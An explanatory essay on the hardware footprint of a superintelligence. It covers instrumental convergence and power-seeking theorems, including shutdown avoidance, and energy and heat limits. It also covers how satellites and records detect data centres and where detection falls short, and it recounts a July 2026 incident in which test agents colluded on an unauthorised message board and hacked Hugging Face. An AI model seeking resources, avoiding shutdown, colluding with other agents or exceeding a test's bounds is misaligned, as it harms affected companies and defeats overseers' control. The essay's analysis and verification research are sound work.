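*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to train a model to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, the computation needed would fall a thousandfold in between six and seven years. If the first superintelligence needed a gigawatt to train, an equally capable one might need a megawatt for the same length of time by the end of that period,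 even without better chips.

That projection extends a trend in text prediction to a capability that no machine had when the researchers measured the trend. It also concerns training, and the computation needed to run a system need not fall at the same rate. Some methods save computation only in very large models, so a small laboratory may not get the full benefit. The trend must also stop somewhere, because any task requires some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows that minimum for general intelligence, and the brain provides only an upper bound, which is the amount of computation it performs.

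As hardware requirements fall, the smallest adequate machine tends to shrink, but this is weaker evidence about the size of the largest machine anyone would build. Curtis and colleagues describe computation on Earth as an "elastic good", meaning that people find new uses for it as it becomes cheaper, so total use can grow even as each task needs less. But their evidence comes from an economy with millions of buyers who want different things, and a single machine with a single purpose might not keep finding new uses. A superintelligence that could fit in one building would outgrow it only if the machine, or whoever controlled it, wanted more computation.

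### Why an agent might want more than it needs

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to protect themselves, preserve their goals and gather resources, whatever their purpose. In 2012, Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases could both use more electricity.

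People might be able to foresee that a superintelligence would gather resources even if they could not foresee its plans. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses the example of a chess program to answer the objection that a superintelligence would be too clever for people to predict at all. A weak player cannot predict the program's next move but can predict that it will win.

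As an argument about hardware, instrumental convergence has four steps.

1. The system has lasting goals and chooses effective means to them.
2. More energy, material and computing power would help it achieve those goals.
3. It would therefore try to get them.
4. It would continue until it had a great deal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws similar distinctions in the debate about AI and human extinction. He argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something because it is useful, and that an agent that does pursue it will not necessarily do so to an extreme. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

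His example applies only partly to hardware. Scruples about harming people would limit what a system took from them, but not necessarily its size. Curtis and colleagues note that space has no biosphere that large-scale energy collection or waste heat could damage. A considerate machine could therefore build there on an enormous scale. It would need some other reason to stay small, such as a dislike of waste, an instruction from its owners, or a lack of anything further to do.

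### What the formal results prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide an imaginary universe into regions. Their agent allocates resources to actions in each region, and some actions yield more resources than they use. The agent picks the strategy that leads to the final state it values most. If resources from a region h would let the agent achieve a better result across the other regions than it could without them, and the agent does not care what happens in h, then every optimal strategy takes resources from h. A mild preference for leaving h alone does not change this, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose in h.

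Their "Bit Universe" is a small example. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disorder. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X, and it can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except h. If the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns either all the bits in h or all but one of them.

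The agent is certain to burn every bit in h only because the condition about zeros gives it more zeros to change than bits to burn. Suppose instead that h has 1,000 bits and there are only ten zeros elsewhere. The agent can burn ten bits in h, turn the ten zeros into ones, and have everything it wants. It would gain nothing by burning the other 990, though it would lose nothing either.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent knows everything relevant about its universe and cares only about the final state, so it doesn't mind how long the work takes. They accept that a real system, working from approximations, might not find the strategies that are best in the model. They still expect a powerful system that roughly maximized something to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

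*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Having more options raises the reward an agent can expect. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, because it will take the better one, and with n states to choose from it can expect n/(n + 1).

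Their theorems do not require rewards to be random in this way. The theorems apply to any assignment of rewards and compare the versions produced by shuffling it among the states. Under certain symmetries, at least as many of these versions favour the action that leaves more options as favour the one that leaves fewer. Being switched off usually leaves a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions the policy with the highest long-run average reward avoids it. Turner and colleagues prove these results for optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments. They only conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

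Keeping options open is a weak reason for unlimited growth. By the formula above, going from 9 options to 99 raises the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.99, but going from 99 to 999 raises it only to 0.999. Each tenfold increase adds about a tenth as much as the one before. If each increase also reduced the expected reward by even a small fixed amount, the agent would stop early.

Gaining power can also be a poor way to reach a goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves this with an example in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The paper calls such an action a detour. One arrangement that gives these figures has three destinations and two roads. The northern road keeps all three destinations within reach, while the eastern road reaches only two of them but gets there sooner. A traveller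 who does not yet know her destination should prefer the northern road, but if she already knows it, she should go east two times in three. Similarly, a system with a definite job may do better to start on it than to spend years building computers first.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replaces rewards along the way with preferences over final outcomes. He asks what an observer could predict about an agent whose preferences were drawn at random. He counts a position as giving more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities of outcomes. If one position improves on another in every direction, an agent with any preferences is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power could improve an agent's position in this way, but he calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" because real resources do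 not help with every possible aim.

Tarsney also proves that we cannot rank some positions without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the other nine should choose A, which rules out the bad outcome, whereas B leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest should choose B, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Tarsney calls the first agent easy to please and the second hard to please.

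According to Tarsney, power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would suit nearly any agent's preferences. The prediction is much weaker when the agent has many strong rivals, since seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things it values. His definition of absolute power does not mention size. In his example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. A superintelligence that people readily obeyed might similarly get what it wanted with very little hardware.

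### How far the critics get

Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting shuffled versions of its rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, however many other ways they could be arranged. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a road crossing than to help her across, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. How a system was trained should be better evidence of its goals than a count of possible goals. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They offer their result for cases where nothing is known about the reward function, and note that designers usually try to specify a good one.

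Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. Turner and colleagues' method treats Dreamland as offering more options than anywhere else, so it predicts that most reward functions would favour going in. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make powerful agents harmless. But if the prediction fails because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents value. The same objection applies to hardware. A larger memory has vastly more possible states, but an agent has a reason to build one only if it cares about what the extra states let it do.

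Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, likewise gives an agent random desires and asks which choices rationality then favours. He finds a bias towards keeping its present desires, another towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards choices that open up more choices later. The last two can conflict. In an online discussion, Gallow explained that more plans begin by gaining power, because power makes more plans possible, but those plans are also less predictable. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. Building a huge computer would involve both effects, since it would create new possibilities but also expose the builder to accidents, delays and opposition.

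Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines accounts of what it means for resources to "promote" a goal, some based on probability and others on how well an action fits the goal. He argues that neither kind supports the dangerous form of the instrumental convergence thesis. On a probability account, whether a second data centre promotes a goal depends on the alternative, because building it may raise the chance of success compared with doing nothing, yet lower it compared with putting the same effort directly into the task. A defender of the thesis can reply that an agent would compare all its options and pick the best, but the defender would then have to show option by option that hardware is useful.

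A large construction project also needs a goal that lasts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the usual assumption that a rational agent must protect its present goals. They argue that instrumental rationality, the choice of suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep those ends. If they are right, rationality alone does not guarantee that a machine that set out to surround a star would still want to do so a thousand years later. It might keep the goal anyway because of how its designers built it.

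These arguments show that intelligence and rationality alone do not determine how large a superintelligence would be. They do not show that it would stay small. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough to worry about. Premise 2 requires more than that, because it supports a claim about superintelligence in general, and a 50 per cent chance would leave half of all such systems outside the argument.

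### A system asked to prove one theorem

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might turn Earth into supercomputers to help with the search. But if the machine found a proof in an afternoon on the hardware it already had, its goal would be fully satisfied, and it seems the machine should stop.

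A common reply is that the machine could never be entirely certain of its proof. If one independent check misses an error one time in a thousand, three checks all miss it one time in a billion. A fourth check could then improve the machine's chance of being right by less than one in a billion, and even a slight reluctance to use electricity would outweigh that. The reply therefore works only for an agent that cares about nothing except being right and has no reason to limit its use of hardware.

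Designers might try to avoid such extremes by building a system that accepts any plan above a fixed standard, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Such a system could, for example, accept a proof with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this may not make a system safe, because building a second, very powerful maximizing agent would also meet the standard, so satisficing allows a small footprint but doesn't guarantee one. Thorstad objects to stories like Minsky's for a different reason. He argues that a capable system would understand the limits that people leave unstated when they ask for something. In a similar case, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. The refusal is evidence of understanding, but a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of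 what it would do if it had the resources to act.

More hardware may help surprisingly little, even if the proof is hard to find. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten choices, and the machine tries every sequence of choices, using one operation for each sequence. With 10²⁵ operations it can search 25 steps deep. If it replaced a one-gigawatt power supply with the entire output of the Sun, it would have about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as much power, and could search 42 steps deep in the same time. Enough mathematical insight to reduce the ten choices to four would let the original machine search 41 steps deep, so in problems like this, insight can replace a very large amount of hardware.

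Even with falling returns, a machine that had run out of insights and cared only about proving the theorem would want the 42nd step. If the theorem were false, or could not be proved from the machine's axioms, the search might never end, and no amount of hardware would satisfy a goal that had looked modest.

### A system that values every further computation

If a machine values computing for its own sake, and values the last operation as much as the first, it never runs out of uses for resources, unlike the Bit Universe agent that has run out of zeros. Every source of energy or material is useful to it unless collecting it uses more computing than it provides. If any superintelligence satisfies premise 2, this one does. A machine that ran simulations of happy lives, and valued each life equally, would have the same reason to expand.

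The kind of footprint a superintelligence leaves depends on what it values. If it values logical steps, reversible computing would let it perform many of them per joule, and it might run short of material for processors and memory before it ran short of power. It could then be very massive and give off comparatively little heat. If it values information from the outside world, it must eventually erase old data to make room, so its demand for power would grow with its activity. A system that cares about total computing over all time might also prefer to save its energy for later, while an impatient one would use it now.

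Distance can reduce the value of growth even for this machine. Curtis and colleagues estimate a delay of about ten minutes between parts of a mind built around a Sun-like star, and suggest that this delay may matter more than available power in determining whether such a system is one mind or a loose federation. Distant hardware adds little if the machine values only the thoughts of a single tightly connected mind, but if it values operations wherever they happen, delay hardly matters and it can keep adding separate computers.

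### A system that wants only security

A machine that wants only to be safe from rivals is easy to please in Tarsney's sense, because it would be content with almost any future in which nobody destroys it. How much hardware it needs depends on its rivals, which makes this the hardest of the three cases to predict. One well-defended site and some backups might be enough against opponents with a few data centres. But if a rival superintelligence doubled its resources every year, the machine might have to do the same. Neither could safely stop first, so both could become enormous even if their aims were modest.

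The machine may not know whether it has rivals, since seeing no sign of them does not rule out distant ones. Preparing for the strongest opponent that physics allows would take as many resources as the machine could get. Curtis and colleagues describe a strategy they call "Spread and Suppress", in which a mind hurries to occupy the best energy source in its galaxy and stops others from establishing themselves. They suggest it might leave a trail of large structures around the energy sources it occupied along the way.

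But size can attract attack. Suppose a small system has a 1 per cent chance of being noticed by a hostile rival and a 10 per cent chance of losing if it is. Its overall risk of losing is 0.1 per cent. If it grows until it would lose only 1 per cent of such conflicts, but its chance of being noticed rises to 20 per cent, the risk doubles to 0.2 per cent. With those numbers it should stay small, but if the rival would have found it anyway, it should grow. So the same desire for security can lead to a very large footprint or a very small one, depending on what the system believes about its rivals.

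## What large computing sites on Earth show to an observer

AI data centres are the only case where people can measure the footprint of large-scale computing. The AI systems they run don't meet Good's definition, but a far more intelligent program would draw the same power if it kept the same chips equally busy.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the power available to the computing equipment at the largest sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle, an Amazon site used by Anthropic, first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) built on the edge of Memphis, Tennessee, is second at about 946 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 is the better example because several groups have watched it independently.

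### A site near one gigawatt

Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, reports in its profile *Colossus 1 & 2* that Colossus 2 takes no electricity from the public grid. Gas turbines at a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, supply it through dedicated lines. Anyone who buys a satellite image can count the turbines, but the counts have varied. Campaign groups that sued over them in April 2026 believed there were 33, the state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. The site's operator was adding turbines that spring, which may explain much of the difference. Cleanview estimates that the 59 could generate about 1.3 gigawatts, but only someone with access to the meters would know how much they were generating at any moment.

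The cooling plant is the most informative part of the site for an outsider. It stands outdoors in long rows of boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes it as a key reason why large sites are discoverable. An observer can count the fans on each box in an image with pixels 30 centimetres across or smaller.

Water use is harder to observe from above. If a site removed a gigawatt of heat entirely by evaporation, it would need about 410 litres of water a second, which the water company would notice. But Colossus 2 uses air-cooled equipment, which evaporates little or no water. The trade directory Data Center Map reports that the company was exploring a plant to recycle wastewater there. An observer can tell from the type of cooling whether a site is likely to need a lot of water, but needs the supplier's records to know how much it uses.

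The site's turbines and computers both give off heat. If the turbines convert 35 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, they give off about 2.4 GW of heat at full power, which is more than the computers do.

Outsiders can measure a site's land area very precisely, but area is a poor guide to electrical power. Epoch AI measured about 3.5 square kilometres for OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which agrees with the 875 acres in a trade report. Abilene's 824 MW comes to about 235 watts per square metre. The first Colossus site covers only 0.39 square kilometres but has around 500 MW of supply, or nearly 1,300 watts per square metre.

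Construction is visible for months before any computer starts running. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse, but frequent enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects the Abilene data center to take around two years and a few thousand workers to build, so local people would notice it without a satellite. Colossus 2 went up faster, partly because xAI began with an existing warehouse. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to the end of February 2025. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers by 22 August, and Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from 8 September. Both concluded that the chillers could handle about 200 MW.

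The chips are indoors, so outsiders depend on records to count them. A SpaceX stock-market filing lists at least 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in three batches, while Cleanview puts the number at roughly 550,000. The manufacturer knows what it sold, and customs officers may know what crossed a border. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes using customs data to track key components. Sales and customs records can show who received the chips without showing which building they are in.

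### From fans to megawatts

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from a satellite image. Epoch partly avoids this problem by measuring the cooling equipment.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, an analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, converts these features into the heat each unit can remove. Then

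computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies the result by a second factor, usually 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. This factor covers additional uses of power, such as the cooling system.

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, corresponds to about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

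Results are usually less accurate. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or twice the model's prediction. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, such as a count of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 946 MW, the likely range would be about 680 to 1,320 MW. Epoch also adjusted the model after seeing some of the comparison figures, so its errors on unfamiliar sites may be larger.

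Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, an implausible figure for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model does not cover some Amazon buildings that have no obvious fans outside, though they can house tens of thousands of chips.

The estimate for Colossus 2 relies mainly on the filing rather than on fans. The filing implies at least 830 MW for the servers, and multiplying this by 1.14, Epoch's usual allowance for other computing equipment, gives 946 MW. Independent estimates from the cooling plant and the turbines are about 850 MW and about 900 MW. The three figures agree within about 11 per cent, which is good evidence that the filing is roughly right. Without the filing, the estimate would have been lower and less certain.

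All these methods measure capacity. A half-empty hall can have a full set of chillers outside, and a satellite that photographs reflected sunlight may not show whether they are running.

### What thermal images add

A thermal camera can show which parts of a site are warm, and therefore probably in use. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution satellite image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu said the image showed activity in the cooling systems and electrical substations in near-real time. The press report *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the image was probably taken in 2023, because the satellite failed in December of that year.

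Repeated images are more useful than a single image. SatVu's *Hot or Not* compares two pictures of a gas-liquefaction plant, where one production unit showed no discernible heat on 3 May 2026 but was clearly warm by 9 July. The same comparison should work for a data centre that has just started up. Drones can do this from much closer, and SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that a thermal drone survey confirmed two units at Abilene were operating. Both companies sell this kind of information, so independent tests of their accuracy would be valuable.

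Estimating a site's power in watts from a thermal image is much harder. A surface at 310 K emits 64 watts per square metre more than one at 300 K, so a square kilometre of roofs and machinery 10 K warmer than its surroundings would radiate only 64 MW more. Most of a gigawatt site's heat leaves in air blown away by fans, and a camera looking down at the roof captures little of that heat. The roof's temperature also changes with wind and sunshine. Thermal images are therefore best at showing that equipment has switched on or off, while the number and size of the fans remain a better guide to power.

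### Sites that nobody has declared

Epoch usually starts its search for a site with a news report, a permit or a company's announcement. Its database covers roughly 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 per cent range 30 to 79), and Epoch acknowledges that sites below 100 MW are easy to miss. It concentrates on large, recent sites and has not tried to find every one, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden.

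Researchers who study possible treaties on AI have asked how well a determined search could find computing sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect sites that match the performance of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 MW, or about a kilowatt per chip including its share of other equipment.

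| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt site stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The computers need about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

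The evidence for the 10 MW figure is limited. It comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed every site below that, but the sample had only four smaller sites, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

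False alarms are another difficulty. If a program checked a million buildings in a country and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to visit a thousand buildings that are not data centres, even if the program never missed a real one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore recommends combining visible and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, information from suppliers, and public sources such as news reports.

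Electricity companies can also look for data centres, because they draw a large, steady load day and night. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to check individually. But smelters, chip factories and bitcoin mines also run around the clock, so searching for steady loads above 10 MW would produce only a shortlist of possible AI sites. With a threshold of 100 kW, the shortlist would include millions of ordinary businesses.

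Chip sales records provide an independent check on the total. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million untraced. At a kilowatt each, a million chips would draw about a gigawatt, so the records alone cannot rule out an unknown site as big as Colossus 2. Such a site is unlikely to go unnoticed, however, because of its buildings, turbines and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten do not put a probability on this, but they say nobody could fully rule out a deliberately secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

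A limit stated in megawatts also becomes less useful as computing improves. Scher and Thiergart report that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If that continued, and the computation needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, a system that needed a gigawatt to train could be trained in the same time with less than 10 MW about three years later. Both trends could slow, but within a few years, observers who can find every 10 MW site today might miss some sites capable of what today's largest can do.

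### Power use and behaviour

Finding a data centre does not show what its programs are doing. An observer would need a record of their behaviour, such as the messages and commands they sent and the changes they made to other computers. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an observer who measured a site's energy use accurately could estimate how many operations it had performed, but the same number of operations could go into designing drugs or breaking into a bank. Epoch lists three companies that use Colossus 2, and the site's power draw does not show whose programs are running.

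An incident in July 2026 shows how little an observer can learn from a computing site's physical footprint. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

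The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune. The attack became public because of its effects on another company's computers, and METR reconstructed it from what the agents had written and done. A satellite would not have helped to detect it. At the rates given earlier for the language model Llama 3.1 405B, 1,200 copies would draw between 70 kW, if they shared hardware perfectly, and 6.7 MW, if each had its own server. OpenAI's agents ran on different models, but even the higher figure is less than 1 per cent of the power of Colossus 2. The agents would also have drawn about the same power if they had kept to the test.

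Inspectors inside a building could learn more. Koopmanschap and Barten describe proposals to measure power and network traffic close to the chips, and to rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. These methods require the operator's cooperation and give a partial record of behaviour. A distant observer would probably recognise a 50 MW building that housed a superintelligence as a data centre but find it very hard to distinguish from others of that size.

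### The planet's heat limit

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly two million times as much.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the warming that waste heat causes directly. If a planet's surface has temperature T₀ without any machines, the rise is

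ΔT = T₀ [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1],

where Q is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre for Earth), and A is the fraction reflected (about 0.3). All the world's data centres together give Q = 0.0001 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by about 0.00003 K. For all human energy use, Q is about 0.04. Greenhouse gases from human activity currently trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so the gas that turbines burn affects the climate mainly through its carbon dioxide.

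If energy use grows by a constant percentage each year, it could eventually heat a planet enough to make it uninhabitable. Balbi and Lingam consider two thresholds: a rapid rise of 6 K, which might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and a rise of about 42 K, at which the planet could start to lose its water. By their formula, these correspond to energy use of about 20 and 170 watts per square metre. From today's 0.04 watts per square metre, growth of 1 per cent a year would reach the first threshold in about 630 years and the second in about 840. At 2 per cent, these times halve. They conclude that at 1 per cent growth, a planet would cease to be habitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

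Greater efficiency would only delay the warming from waste heat. If every use of energy released a tenth as much heat, growth in energy use of 1 per cent a year would cancel the reduction in about 230 years. Solar power on the ground helps more, since it adds heat only by making the surface darker, but covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would still warm Earth by about 27 K.

Balbi and Lingam also calculate that such a planet could support a Kardashev type of at most 0.85 to 0.9, which appears to be too low. A type of 0.9 means 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square metre, and their own formula gives only 0.6 K of warming at that power. The 6 K danger point corresponds to a type of about 1.0.

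The limit depends on what lives on the planet. A machine doesn't need forests or drinking water, and would stay within the limit only if it, or whoever controlled it, valued living things. But it would still have to get rid of its heat. By the same simple formula, ignoring the effects of steam, a surface at the boiling point of water corresponds to about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of waste heat, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A machine that used much more power than that would have to put its hardware off the planet.

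### Data centres in orbit

Several organisations already plan to move computing off the planet, for more immediate reasons. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in 2025, would use a group of solar-powered satellites linked by light beams. Garrett notes that such proposals rely on uninterrupted sunlight and on cooling by radiation to the cold sky. NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, adds in *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) that orbital data centres would relieve strained electricity grids and could process satellite data without first sending it to the ground. It considers them unlikely to match the cost of ground sites in the near term.

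SpaceNews reported that on 14 May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 of a planned network of 2,800 satellites connected by lasers.

Because a computer in space has to radiate its heat, it needs large panels. A flat one that radiates from both faces needs an area of

A = P / [2εσ(T⁴ − T₀⁴)],

where P is the power, ε is the emissivity (1 for an ideal surface) and T₀ is the 2.7 K temperature of the background radiation that fills space. At 300 K each square metre of panel gets rid of about 920 watts, so a gigawatt needs about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. Running the panels at 330 K would reduce this to about 0.74 square kilometres. Earth's own heat has the opposite effect in a low orbit. If one face of a 300 K panel looked straight down, it could absorb up to 240 watts per square metre, and the area needed would rise towards 1.5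 square kilometres.

The solar panels would be even bigger, at about 3.7 square kilometres for a gigawatt of electricity, assuming 20 per cent efficiency and full sunlight. A radiator built as a single sheet about a kilometre across would look about a fifth as wide as the full Moon when it passed overhead at 600 kilometres, and people could see its shape without a telescope. Dividing the site into 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each would reduce the radiator on each one to about 110 square metres, but the total area would stay the same.

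Most of the heat from an orbiting computer goes straight into space, so growth in orbit could continue well beyond the planet's heat limit. The limit for solar power is the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 7 × 10¹⁵ times the 55 GW that data centres use now. The table gives the time needed to grow from current use to that level and to some lower ones.

| Level | Power (W) | Years at 1% a year | Years at 10% a year | Years if doubling annually |
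|---|---|---|---|---|
| All present human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 590 | 62 | 9 |
| Waste heat that warms Earth by 6 K | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 1,220 | 127 | 18 |
| Waste heat that warms Earth by 42 K | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 1,430 | 150 | 21 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3,670 | 383 | 53 |

Power use at the largest single site has recently grown at close to a doubling each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At the seven-month rate, capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, and if chips become 1.6 times as efficient in that time, power roughly doubles. Garrett cites simple growth models in which energy demand rises at such AI-era rates, and the move from using a planet's energy to using a star's takes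 centuries instead of millennia.

Those rates come from a few years of very heavy investment. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power. At that price, ten annual doublings from 55 GW would cost about $2,000 trillion, nearly twenty times the world's current annual economic output. Costs would have to fall enormously for the doubling to last even one decade, let alone five. A superintelligence might achieve that by automating mines and factories, but its growth rate would then depend on how quickly those factories could build more factories and how much material was within reach.

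## The heat of a computer powered by a star

A computer that ran on all of the Sun's light would have to give off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, however it worked. Its designers could choose the temperature of that heat by building closer to the Sun or farther away. Their choice would affect how much computing the machine could do, how much material it needed, and which wavelengths a distant observer would have to search to find it. Wright used the energy and entropy of light to derive the physical limits on such a machine.

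### Distance sets the temperature

Wright treats the star as a perfectly black ball with radius R⋆ and surface temperature T⋆. Its luminosity L, the total power it radiates, is its surface area times the power from each square metre:

L = 4πR⋆²σT⋆⁴.

Now suppose that a layer of solar panels at distance R from the star's centre catches all of its light. Each panel powers a computer and radiates the heat from its outer face at temperature T, so the whole layer gives off 4πR²σT⁴. In a steady state this heat must equal L. Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling the common factors leaves

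T = T⋆ √(R⋆/R).

Panels four times as far from the star have half the temperature in kelvin. The Sun has a radius of 696,000 kilometres and a surface temperature of 5,772 K, so the formula puts panels at 300 K at a distance of 1.7 astronomical units (au), where 1 au is Earth's distance from the Sun. Panels at 10 K would be about 1,550 au away, some 50 times as far out as Neptune.

Real panels would also radiate inwards, and some of that heat would fall back on the star. Wright avoids this complication by assuming the panels have optical circulators, which let light through in one direction and divert it in the other. He claims only that physics permits circulators on this scale, not that anyone would build them. Omitting the circulators would change the computing rate of a complete shell by a few per cent at most.

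### Entropy sets the computing rate

Erasing a bit adds at least k ln 2 of entropy to the surroundings. A machine in a steady state accumulates neither energy nor entropy, so it has to send the entropy away with its heat. Starlight also brings in some entropy, so the machine can erase bits only as fast as the difference between the outgoing and incoming entropy allows.

Each square metre of a black surface radiates entropy at a rate of (4/3)σT³, a third more than the heat it radiates, σT⁴, divided by its temperature. The factor of 4/3 can be derived by treating the surface as if it were warmed from absolute zero in small steps. A step from T to T + dT raises the heat it emits by 4σT³ dT. Dividing this by T gives an added entropy of 4σT² dT, and the steps add up to (4/3)σT³. The total exceeds σT³ because the heat added in the colder steps carries more entropy per joule.

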